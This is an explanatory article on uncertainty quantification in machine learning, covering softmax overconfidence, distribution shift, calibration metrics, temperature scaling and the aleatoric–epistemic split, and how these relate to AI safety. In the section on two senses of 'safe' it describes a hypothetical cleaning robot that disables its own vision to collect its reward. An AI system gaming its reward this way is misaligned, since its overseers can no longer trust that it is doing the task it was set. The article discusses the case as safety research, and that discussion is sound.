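# Uncertainty quantification in machine learning and its relationship to AI safety

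## What uncertainty quantification is and how it entered AI safety

Uncertainty quantification (UQ) is the branch of machine learning that estimates how likely a model's output is to be wrong. Its methods give an output an estimated probability of error, or a range that should contain the true value. Engineers use the same name for the study of error in computer simulations. AI safety researchers took up the subject around 2016, because a system that flags its likely mistakes gives people a chance to step in before those mistakes cause harm.

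A program that reads handwritten zip codes shows the basic difficulty. It takes an image of one digit and picks an answer from 0 to 9. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Rudner and Toner (2024) consider what happens when a bug has splattered across the page. The program cannot answer "none of the above", so it has to divide a total probability of one among the ten digits even though there is no digit to read.

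The program is a trained model, meaning a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A training procedure sets the parameters by running through thousands of labelled images and nudging the numbers until the outputs match the labels well. For each new image the function computes ten raw scores $z_0, \dots, z_9$, one per digit. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

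$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These ten probabilities are the model's predictive distribution for the image. If the blot has two roundish lobes, "8" might score 4, "3" might score 1 and the other eight digits might score 0. The exponentials are then about 54.6, 2.7 and eight ones, which sum to 65.3, so "8" gets a probability of 84%. If the lobes were a little rounder and "8" scored 6, its probability would be 97%. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 100 from all ten, as if the image resembled no digit, would leave the probabilities unchanged.

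This happens with real networks too. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then fed it random noise. The network gave its top digit an average probability of 91% on the noise, higher than the 86% it gave on real digits that it misclassified. They attributed this high confidence largely to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small additions to a score into large changes in probability.

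Developers did not design these numbers to measure uncertainty. Training rewards accurate outputs and penalises confident errors on the training images, but Rudner and Toner point out that this need not produce good calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Adding an eleventh answer for "not a digit" only partly helps, because a model learns an answer from examples and developers have no collection of images that represents everything a non-digit could be.

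The softmax probabilities still carry information. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how well they separate digits from noise and found an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen digit gets a higher top probability than a randomly chosen noise image (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). So static tends to score lower than real digits, even though 91% is a poor estimate of the network's chance of being right about it. The separation gets worse when the strange inputs look nearly normal. AUROC fell to 0.61 for a model that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text and tested on blog text of a similar style.

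This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A self-driving car trained in San Francisco has probably had no training on snow, so it is more likely to fail in a Boston winter. Engineers who know about the move can prepare for it. The harder case, as Rudner and Toner stress, is a shift that nobody foresaw, because confidence estimates that were accurate in the laboratory can become unreliable along with the predictions when the data changes.

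### How language models produce text

Language models work the same way. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns the scores into a predictive distribution for the next token. The software picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*). For example, an answer made of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36.

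That figure is the probability of one exact wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, but the probability is split between them, so the figure for either one may be low even if the model has learned the answer well. The digit reader doesn't have this problem because each of its ten outputs has a different meaning.

Developers build these models in two stages. They first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They then turn this text predictor into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example conversations, people's ratings of answers, or tasks whose results a computer can check. Post-training also makes the token probabilities depend partly on which answers were approved, rather than only on how often a continuation appears in text.

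### From simulations to neural networks

In engineering, UQ developed around simulations of things that are hard or impossible to test. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, traces the discipline to the spread of such simulations. Its example is a Department of Energy programme, established in 1995, to predict by computer how nuclear weapons perform and whether they remain safe. The department has funded UQ research more widely since the early 2000s. Its short history of that work, *Uncertainty Quantification*, lists fusion power, the electricity grid, and aircraft and car design among the uses of UQ.

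A typical study starts with the inputs that engineers do not know exactly, such as the thermal conductivity of a material. They give each one a range or a probability distribution, run the simulation many times on random draws, and look at the spread of the results. They then add the model's own error, estimated by comparing simulations with experiments. According to a 2012 report from the US National Academies, engineers can reasonably expect errors of about the size seen before when conditions are close to those of past experiments. New conditions may involve physical effects that the model leaves out, and then past errors are a poor guide. The report adds that in problems with many parameters, virtually every new case is an extrapolation beyond past experiments.

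This is close to what machine learning calls distribution shift. The problem is worse in machine learning because a neural network usually has only the regularities it learned from its training data, while an engineering simulation rests on physical laws that hold in both Boston and San Francisco.

Neural network researchers developed their own methods for quantifying uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) begins its timeline with David MacKay's 1992 work and Radford Neal's 1995 work on Bayesian neural networks. Ordinary training produces one value for each parameter, while the Bayesian approach keeps a probability distribution over parameter values, called the posterior, and averages the predictions of all the networks that remain plausible given the data. If their predictions for an input differ, the averaged prediction is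 more spread out. However, researchers can compute the exact posterior only for the simplest networks.

Interest revived once deep learning had made large networks useful and researchers had found approximations that required less computation. Bayes by Backprop (2015) learns a spread as well as a value for every parameter. Monte Carlo dropout (2016) switches off random parts of a network while it makes predictions and measures how much the answers vary. Deep ensembles (2017) train several networks separately and compare their predictions. Car accidents made the work more urgent. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) opens with the first death involving an assisted-driving system, in May 2016, when the perception software mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Kendall and Gal suggest that the system would likely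 have avoided disaster if it had been able to assign high uncertainty to its mistake. That is plausible, but it assumes that the uncertainty estimate would have been high in that case, and the network that was 91% sure about static is a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

Researchers turned to language models after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rudner and Toner describe an early conversation in which the chatbot named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal, changed to the sailfish, and went back to the falcon. In 2024, they wrote that a few researchers were only beginning to explore UQ for language models. By November 2026, Liang and colleagues had surveyed a large literature in which uncertainty estimates prompt a model to decline a question, check an answer against a document, ask what the user meant or reason for longer. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) complain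 in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most research still studies single questions with single answers, while companies increasingly deploy agents, models that carry out long tasks by taking actions and reacting to the results.

### How the field met AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) did more than any other paper to put uncertainty quantification on the safety agenda. It lists five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. One of the five is distribution shift, which the paper illustrates with an office-cleaning robot. If the robot was trained on factory floors, it may use chemicals that ruin an office, and if it has never seen a pet, it may try to wash one with soap. Amodei and colleagues want a system that often performs well in a new environment and "knows when it is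 performing badly", so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. They also note that detecting poor performance solves only part of the problem, because there may be no time to ask in an emergency and it is not always obvious what to ask.

Some researchers made uncertainty part of the definition of safety. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) defines safety as minimising both the risk of harmful outcomes and the epistemic uncertainty about them, which is roughly the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. On this view, standard training is incomplete as an approach to safety because it minimises average error over the available data but doesn't address epistemic uncertainty.

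Five years later, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. They put calibration and anomaly detection under monitoring. They argued that operators who cannot tell when to trust a model and when to override it may defer to it too much and give up control, and that operators stop paying attention to a detector that raises too many false alarms. They treated alignment, by which they meant building models that represent and safely pursue human values, as a separate problem with separate methods. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, a 2025 survey, connects research on the two topics more closely. It pairs particular causes of shift with particular safety problems and argues that methods from each area can be used in the other.

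The Rudner and Toner brief presented the idea to policymakers as building systems that "know what they don't know". A chatbot could show a confidence score beside each answer, and a car could sound an alarm in a scene it cannot handle. Rudner and Toner write that such a system could be useful where it performs well without causing harm where it doesn't. They group the methods into four families: deterministic methods, ensembles, conformal prediction and Bayesian inference. They judge that these methods improve uncertainty estimates in most settings, but that none offers a guarantee without assumptions that tend to fail in real use. They also warn designers against treating high confidence as proof that a model is right.

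### Two senses of "safe"

A system can be safe in the sense of *reliable*, meaning few of its errors go unnoticed, or in the sense of *aligned*, meaning it pursues acceptable goals. Even a flawless uncertainty estimate would not make every system harmless, because a reliable system can still pursue harmful goals. Amodei and colleagues made much the same distinction when they sorted accidents by cause. In some accidents, the designer chose the right objective but the system acted on bad beliefs, like the robot that soaps the cat. In others, the objective itself was wrong, and the system would cause harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data.

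"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates a wrong objective with a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and might disable its own vision. The robot's prediction that this will earn the full reward can be confident, well calibrated and correct. A method that flags likely mistakes would not flag this one, because the robot has made no mistake about anything it was trained to predict. UQ as the field has mostly practised it bears on reliability, and it would be a stretch to count progress there as progress on alignment.

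There is some overlap. Designers can often recognise a good outcome but cannot check every case. The cleaning robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but set aside a stray phone, and its owners do not want to be asked about every object on the floor. If the robot could estimate its uncertainty well, it could ask only about the objects it is unsure of, and its owners could teach it more of what they want in the limited time they have.

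An uncertainty estimate is useful only if something acts on it. Psychologists use the term metacognition for a system's assessment of its own thinking (monitoring) together with its use of that assessment to change what it does (control). In an AI system, the term describes a function and doesn't imply consciousness. UQ provides candidate methods for monitoring. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) adds that monitoring counts as metacognitive only if its result is available for later evaluation or control. The zip-code reader's 84% has no effect on sorting until the machine has a rule for it, such as sending any envelope below 95% to a clerk.

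## Calibration, discrimination and how they are scored

A model's confidence can be calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa. A mail-sorting machine that sends an envelope to a clerk whenever its confidence is below 95% needs both properties. It needs calibration so that about 95% of the readings it makes with 95% confidence are correct. It also needs discrimination so that its confidence is lower for envelopes it misreads than for those it reads correctly.

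Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual formal definition of calibration. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the model's answer, $Y$ the true answer and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. This definition covers only the model's top answer. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, use the term full calibration for a stricter version. It requires every probability in the predictive distribution to match the observed frequencies, including the 4% that a digit classifier might give to "3".

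### Two forecasters

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and two forecasters attach a confidence to each answer. Forecaster A gives 70% to all of them. Forecaster B gives 95% to each of the 70 right answers and 60% to each of the 30 wrong ones.

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

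$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Forecaster A has an ECE of zero. With ten bins, B's confidence differs from its accuracy by 5 points on its right answers and 60 points on its wrong answers, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.215. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

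AUROC, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used to compare digits with noise, measures discrimination when it compares right answers with wrong ones. Ties count as half, so B scores 1 and A scores 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so B would still score 1 if it gave 100% to right answers and 99% to wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) uses this example to show how overconfident a perfect discriminator can be.

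Two further scores depend on both properties. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A's Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and B's is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.6² ≈ 0.11. Log loss is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It becomes infinite if a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens, while the Brier penalty for one answer never exceeds 1.

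| | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Forecaster B | 0.215 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

Which forecaster is more useful depends on the decision. If a reviewer has time to check 30 answers, only the order of the confidences matters. Checking the 30 answers in which B is least confident finds all 30 errors, while with A the reviewer has to pick at random and will find about nine. If a company wants to set money aside for errors in the whole batch, it needs an accurate estimate of how many there are. A's confidences imply 30 errors, which is right, and B's imply 15.5.

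Many decisions need both calibration and discrimination. Suppose an uncaught error costs $100 and a check that always catches it costs $50. Checking then saves money on average when the chance of error is above 50%. B's 60% implies a 40% chance of error, so someone who trusts that number checks nothing. The 30 errors then cost $3,000, while checking those 30 answers would have cost $1,500.

### Proper scoring rules

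The Brier score and log loss have a property that ECE lacks. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they actually believe, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If a forecaster believes that an answer is right with probability $q$ and states $p$, the expected score is

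$$\begin{aligned} \mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2] &= q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 \\ &= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q) \end{aligned}$$

The forecaster cannot change $q(1-q)$, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $p = q$.

Some scoring rules look reasonable but reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. The linear score, for example, is the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but claiming the event is certain raises the expected score to 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery list this rule among those that are intuitively appealing but improper.

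Much of this theory came from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier proposed his score in a meteorology journal in 1950. Bröcker (2008) recounts in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that researchers first thought of scores as a reward system to get human experts to state their judgments as probabilities. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the approach also had applications in economics and psychology by the 1970s.

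The same algebra splits the Brier score of a whole batch into two parts. Group the answers by stated confidence $p$, and let $\pi$ be the share of right answers in each group. Then

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-\pi)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\pi(1-\pi)]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The refinement term is small when the answers in each group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so it reflects how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. Forecaster A's 0.21 comes entirely from refinement, and Forecaster B's 0.11 entirely from calibration error. Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score splits this way when the number of possible outcomes is finite.

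Only the calibration part is easy to repair afterwards. Someone who knows B's record can relabel 95% as 100% and 60% as 0%, which reduces the Brier score to zero. No relabelling helps A, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves in general that recalibration changes only the calibration term, and that discrimination stays the same, apart from ties, if the recalibration never reverses the order of two confidences. A developer with some labelled data can therefore fix poor calibration fairly easily, but needs a better source of confidence to fix poor discrimination.

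### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues made calibration a standard topic in deep learning. Researchers in 2005 had found that small neural networks were well calibrated on yes/no tasks, and Guo and colleagues tested whether this was still true of much larger ones. They measured ECE with 15 bins for 19 combinations of network and dataset, using six image collections and four collections of news articles or film reviews. Most of the networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour pictures in 100 classes, a 110-layer network was more accurate than an old 5-layer one, but its ECE was 16.5%, compared with 4.9%. The 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy.

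ECE tended to be higher in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with little weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values. Guo and colleagues' training curves suggest a cause, though the team did not claim to have proved it. Once a network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, it can further reduce its log loss on them by becoming more confident. During one stretch of training on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while overfitting made the test log loss worse.

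The repair they recommend, temperature scaling, has one adjustable number. It divides all the raw scores (logits) by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The developer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples held back from training. A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With $T = 2$, the digit reader's 84% for the blot that looked like an "8" falls to 43%. The highest score stays the highest, so the model's answers and its accuracy don't change.

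| Dataset and network | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 pictures, 110-layer ResNet | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 pictures, 5-layer LeNet | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ImageNet photographs, 152-layer ResNet | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| 20 News articles, averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters articles, averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on every dataset except Reuters, where the model was already well calibrated. More flexible corrections could do much worse. On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling had to fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 held-out images, and it raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.49%. Guo and colleagues concluded that most of the miscalibration was a single overall excess of confidence. They assumed that the held-out and test data came from the same distribution, so their result does not cover distribution shift.

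Their description of modern networks is now out of date. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer et al. (2021) compared 180 image models and found that several newer families, including Vision Transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the models of 2017. The newer families remained better calibrated after temperature scaling was applied to all the models. Minderer et al. also compared two models from one family when users could reject a prediction for a fixed penalty. One model had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%, so a small improvement in calibration may not justify a large loss of accuracy.

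The idea of recalibration has held up well. Berta and colleagues tested dozens of recalibration methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, using image and tabular data. Smooth correction functions did better than methods that sort confidences into bins and correct each bin separately, and general-purpose learning algorithms were not competitive.

### Objections to ECE

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Forecaster B's ECE was 21.5% with ten bins. With only two, split at 50%, all its answers fall in the upper bin, where the average confidence is 84.5% and the accuracy 70%, so the ECE drops to 14.5%. Wide bins can lower the ECE because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Very narrow bins can inflate it. If forecaster A's confidences varied slightly around 70% and every answer had its own bin, each gap would be about 30 or 70 points and the ECE about 42%, even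 though A is calibrated.

Minderer and colleagues found that this second bias is smaller for more accurate models. In one model family, changing the number of bins reversed the apparent relationship between accuracy and calibration. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) point out in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of ECE without assumptions about the data, so more careful binning cannot fully solve the problem. They propose a substitute, rankECE, that compares predictions with neighbouring confidence values.

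The effect of the number of bins varies in practice. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. The model's stated confidences cluster on a few round numbers such as 95 and 100, so moving a bin boundary can move a large share of the answers into a different bin. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which studies models that label every pixel of an image, the ranking of recalibration methods was the same from 20 bins to 50, plausibly because images supply enough pixels to fill the bins.

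A more basic objection is that an uninformative forecaster can get a perfect ECE, as A does. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that anyone can bring a model's ECE to zero by replacing every confidence with the model's overall accuracy, which discards the model's information about which cases are hard. Something similar can happen unintentionally. *RCProb* (2026) compares ways of turning large collections of decision trees into readable rules. The method with the lowest ECE had an average confidence and an accuracy of 72%. RCProb, the paper's own method, was overconfident, with 91% confidence and 86% accuracy, but had much better Brier scores and log loss.

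Researchers usually turn to proper scores because these penalise a forecaster for discarding information. Berta and colleagues therefore judge a recalibration method by how much it improves a proper score rather than how much it lowers ECE.

Proper scores also carry assumptions about which mistakes matter most. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, asked which metrics rank models in the same order as their usefulness for decisions. ECE did not do so for any type of decision they analysed. The Brier score and log loss did for yes/no decisions, but only under particular assumptions about how bad it is to act on a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one. That comparison determines the threshold, the probability above which a user should act on an answer. The Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold from 0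 to 1, while log loss gives most weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where one of the two mistakes matters far less than the other.

Forecaster B shows why the weights matter. It causes no mistakes at any threshold between 60% and 95%, so a user with a threshold of 80% would lose nothing by relying on it. Nearly all of its Brier score comes from thresholds below 60%, where users accept its wrong answers. Schneider and colleagues propose weighting the thresholds by the losses that users are likely to face. This seems right when those losses are roughly known, and the Brier score is a reasonable default when they aren't. None of the standard metrics that Schneider and colleagues examined matched usefulness for picking the best few items from a long list.

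### Calibration within groups

Confidence can also be calibrated on average but wrong for particular groups of questions. Suppose 50 of the 100 questions were in English, with 45 answered correctly, and 50 were in Welsh, with 25 answered correctly. Forecaster A's 70% is calibrated overall, but it is 20 points too low for English and 20 points too high for Welsh.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration to deal with this. Their concern was discrimination in the everyday sense. A lender could give every member of a poor community that community's average chance of repaying a loan, which is calibrated for the community as a whole but unfair to its creditworthy members. Multicalibration starts from a collection of groups, which can overlap. For every group $S$ and every predicted value $v$, it requires

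$$\left| \, v - \mathbb{E}[\, p^*_i \mid i \in S,\ x_i = v \,] \, \right| \le \alpha$$

where $x_i$ is the prediction for person $i$, $p^*_i$ is the true probability and $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. The groups must be reasonably large, and it must be possible to tell from the data who belongs to them.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that corrects an existing model step by step until it meets this condition, and they prove that the correction need not increase squared error. In the example, the algorithm would change A's predictions to 90% for English and 50% for Welsh. This would lower the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17 and raise AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.74, so calibrating within informative groups also gives the model some discrimination.

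Multicalibration is computationally demanding. The algorithm's running time grows with the number of groups, and for richly defined collections of groups, the task is as hard as finding rules that do slightly better than chance on noisy data, a known difficult problem in learning theory. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) adds that full multicalibration is infeasible in practice when there are more than a few possible answers.

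### Reporting calibration as standard

Language model developers rarely publish any of these numbers. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) looked at public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration score, although the report for the earlier GPT-4 had included one.

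They argue that benchmark results leave out calibration scores out of habit. A calibration score needs only a confidence and a right-or-wrong judgment for each answer, which most benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multiple choice can already supply. Open-ended writing is harder to score because neither confidence nor correctness has an agreed definition there. They want every benchmark result to include a calibration score, and reviewers to treat a missing one as a flaw in method. They are concerned about users who trust a confident mistake, and also about researchers who use models to grade other models and write training data, often assuming without testing that the models' confidence is reliable.

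Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. That is doubtful for any system that sends its least certain answers to a person, because the order of the confidences determines which answers the person sees. AUROC is also difficult to compare across models because it partly reflects how good each model is at the underlying task (psychologists' meta-d′ is an attempt to correct for this). If leaderboards added a column for ECE alone, a developer could rank first on it by using forecaster A's method, so they would need to report a proper score as well.

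*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends reporting both ECE and the Brier score alongside accuracy, and stating the binning method. It adds that a comparison between models that can decline to answer is strictly fair only if they answer the same share of the questions. In the English and Welsh example, a model that gave every answer 90% confidence would have an ECE of 20% over all 100 questions, but an ECE of zero if it declined the Welsh ones.

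## Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

A model can be right to give 50% confidence for two different reasons. When it predicts a fair coin flip, it can do no better than 50%, and, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out, no extra context or training data would help. Researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric, from the Latin word for dice, and attribute it to noise or ambiguity in the data. A model that gives 50% to a yes/no question about an obscure Welsh village may have had too little training data about Wales. They call this second kind of uncertainty epistemic, from the Greek word for knowledge, and attribute it to what the model has not learned.

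A good calibration score does not show whether uncertainty comes from noise in the data or ignorance in the model, because calibration should reflect the total of the two, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes. The zip-code reader's output does not show the source either, since it might give 50% to "3" and 50% to "8" both for a scrawl that people would also argue about and for a squashed bug.

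The difference matters for safety because the two cases call for different responses. A car that does not recognise what is in front of it should slow down or hand over to the driver, and its developers should collect more examples. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz et al., 2026) cites medical work that uses high epistemic uncertainty to flag unreliable cases for review. If the uncertainty comes from chance, collecting more of the same data does not help, but a system with accurate estimates of the odds can use them to plan. Noise can still be a reason to hold back when the stakes are high.

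### Splitting total uncertainty in two

To tell the two kinds apart, researchers usually take several models that all fit the training data, such as the members of an ensemble or draws from a Bayesian posterior, and check whether they agree. They measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and 1 bit when two answers have 50% each. Let $p_\theta$ be the predictive distribution of the model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average of these distributions over all the models. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average, and it splits as follows:

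$$\begin{aligned} H(\bar{p}) &= -\mathbb{E}_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) \log_2 \bar{p}(y) \\ &= \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(p_\theta)\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) \log_2 \frac{p_\theta(y)}{\bar{p}(y)}}_{\text{epistemic}} \end{aligned}$$

The first line replaces $\bar{p}(y)$ outside the logarithm with the average of $p_\theta(y)$, and the second adds and subtracts $\log_2 p_\theta(y)$. The aleatoric term is the average entropy of the individual models, which is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was right. The epistemic term is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, or how much knowing the right model would reduce uncertainty on average. It is an average of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how far each model's prediction is from the mean, and it is zero only if all the models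 agree.

Here is the split for pairs of models answering a yes/no question, in bits:

| Model 1 (yes/no) | Model 2 (yes/no) | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 50/50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 50/50 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 90/10 | 70/30 | 80/20 | 0.722 | 0.675 | 0.047 |

The average alone does not distinguish the first three pairs. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) write in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that the decomposition became one of the most influential frameworks in the field after Yarin Gal's 2016 thesis.

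### Where the definitions conflict

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) make the best-known attack on the distinction in *Position*, a paper about uncertainty in language model agents. They argue that researchers define the two kinds of uncertainty in contradictory ways, that estimates do not separate the two in practice, and that the distinction breaks down in conversation.

Their opening example is the second pair in the table. Suppose only two of infinitely many models still fit the data, one that gives "yes" a probability of 1 and one that gives it a probability of 0. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models that remain. Other researchers define it by distance from the training data, and they would need to know how many training examples lie nearby.

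The counting view draws on work by Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, who listed properties that a sensible measure should have in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022). One is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest under complete ignorance, which they represent by treating every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Mutual information fails this test because it gives 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty for complete ignorance (with 0.72 bits aleatoric) but 1 bit for the belief split between two certainties. Another property is that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when a range of plausible probabilities moves up or down without changing width. Mutual information changes slightly, from 0.039 bits for the range from 30% to 70% to 0.043 bits for 45% to 85%. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that it measures conflict between hypotheses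 more than ignorance.

Alamri and colleagues reply that each measure follows from a choice of loss. Log loss leads to the entropy split, and it gives a given change in probability more weight near 0 or 1 than near 50%. They see Wimmer's objections as objections to log loss. This explains well why the measures differ, though a developer still has to choose one. Mutual information is 1 bit in the disputed example because learning which hypothesis is true would settle the question, but it should not be read as a general measure of how little a model knows.

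Wimmer and colleagues raise another objection, which is harder to answer. A model that is uncertain about a coin's bias is also uncertain about how noisy its flips are, so the model's aleatoric estimate depends on its epistemic uncertainty. They trained image classifiers on growing shares of two datasets. If the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty worked, the aleatoric estimate should have risen towards the true noise level, but in three cases out of four it started high and fell. When they shrank the images to as little as 3×3 pixels, the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low even though accuracy had fallen sharply.

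Kirchhof and colleagues' next example is a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. The line will have large errors no matter how much data is used to fit it. These errors are aleatoric if "irreducible" means that no straight line could remove them, but epistemic if it means that no model of any kind could, because a curved model would remove them. A developer who dismisses the errors as noise may never try a curved model.

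Wizgall and colleagues count the deployed model's error as part of epistemic uncertainty, along with the spread of explanations that fit the data. Most of the methods they tested tracked the spread more closely than the two combined. A model that is too simple can therefore make bad predictions with low reported epistemic uncertainty, which is a serious weakness when the estimate is used as a safety signal.

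### Whether the estimates separate in practice

The main empirical evidence against the split comes from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), which applied the entropy decomposition to twelve methods that produce a range of predictions for each image and compared how the two halves ranked the images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the rank correlation between the halves ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. With correlations this high, the second half adds very little information to the first.

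Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet, so models have also learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues put this part of the correlation at 0.45 or less. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score was unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, so it seems to be free of aleatoric uncertainty. It was also the best detector of corrupted images, but the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of the same strength, and its advantage disappeared when the corruptions were one level stronger.

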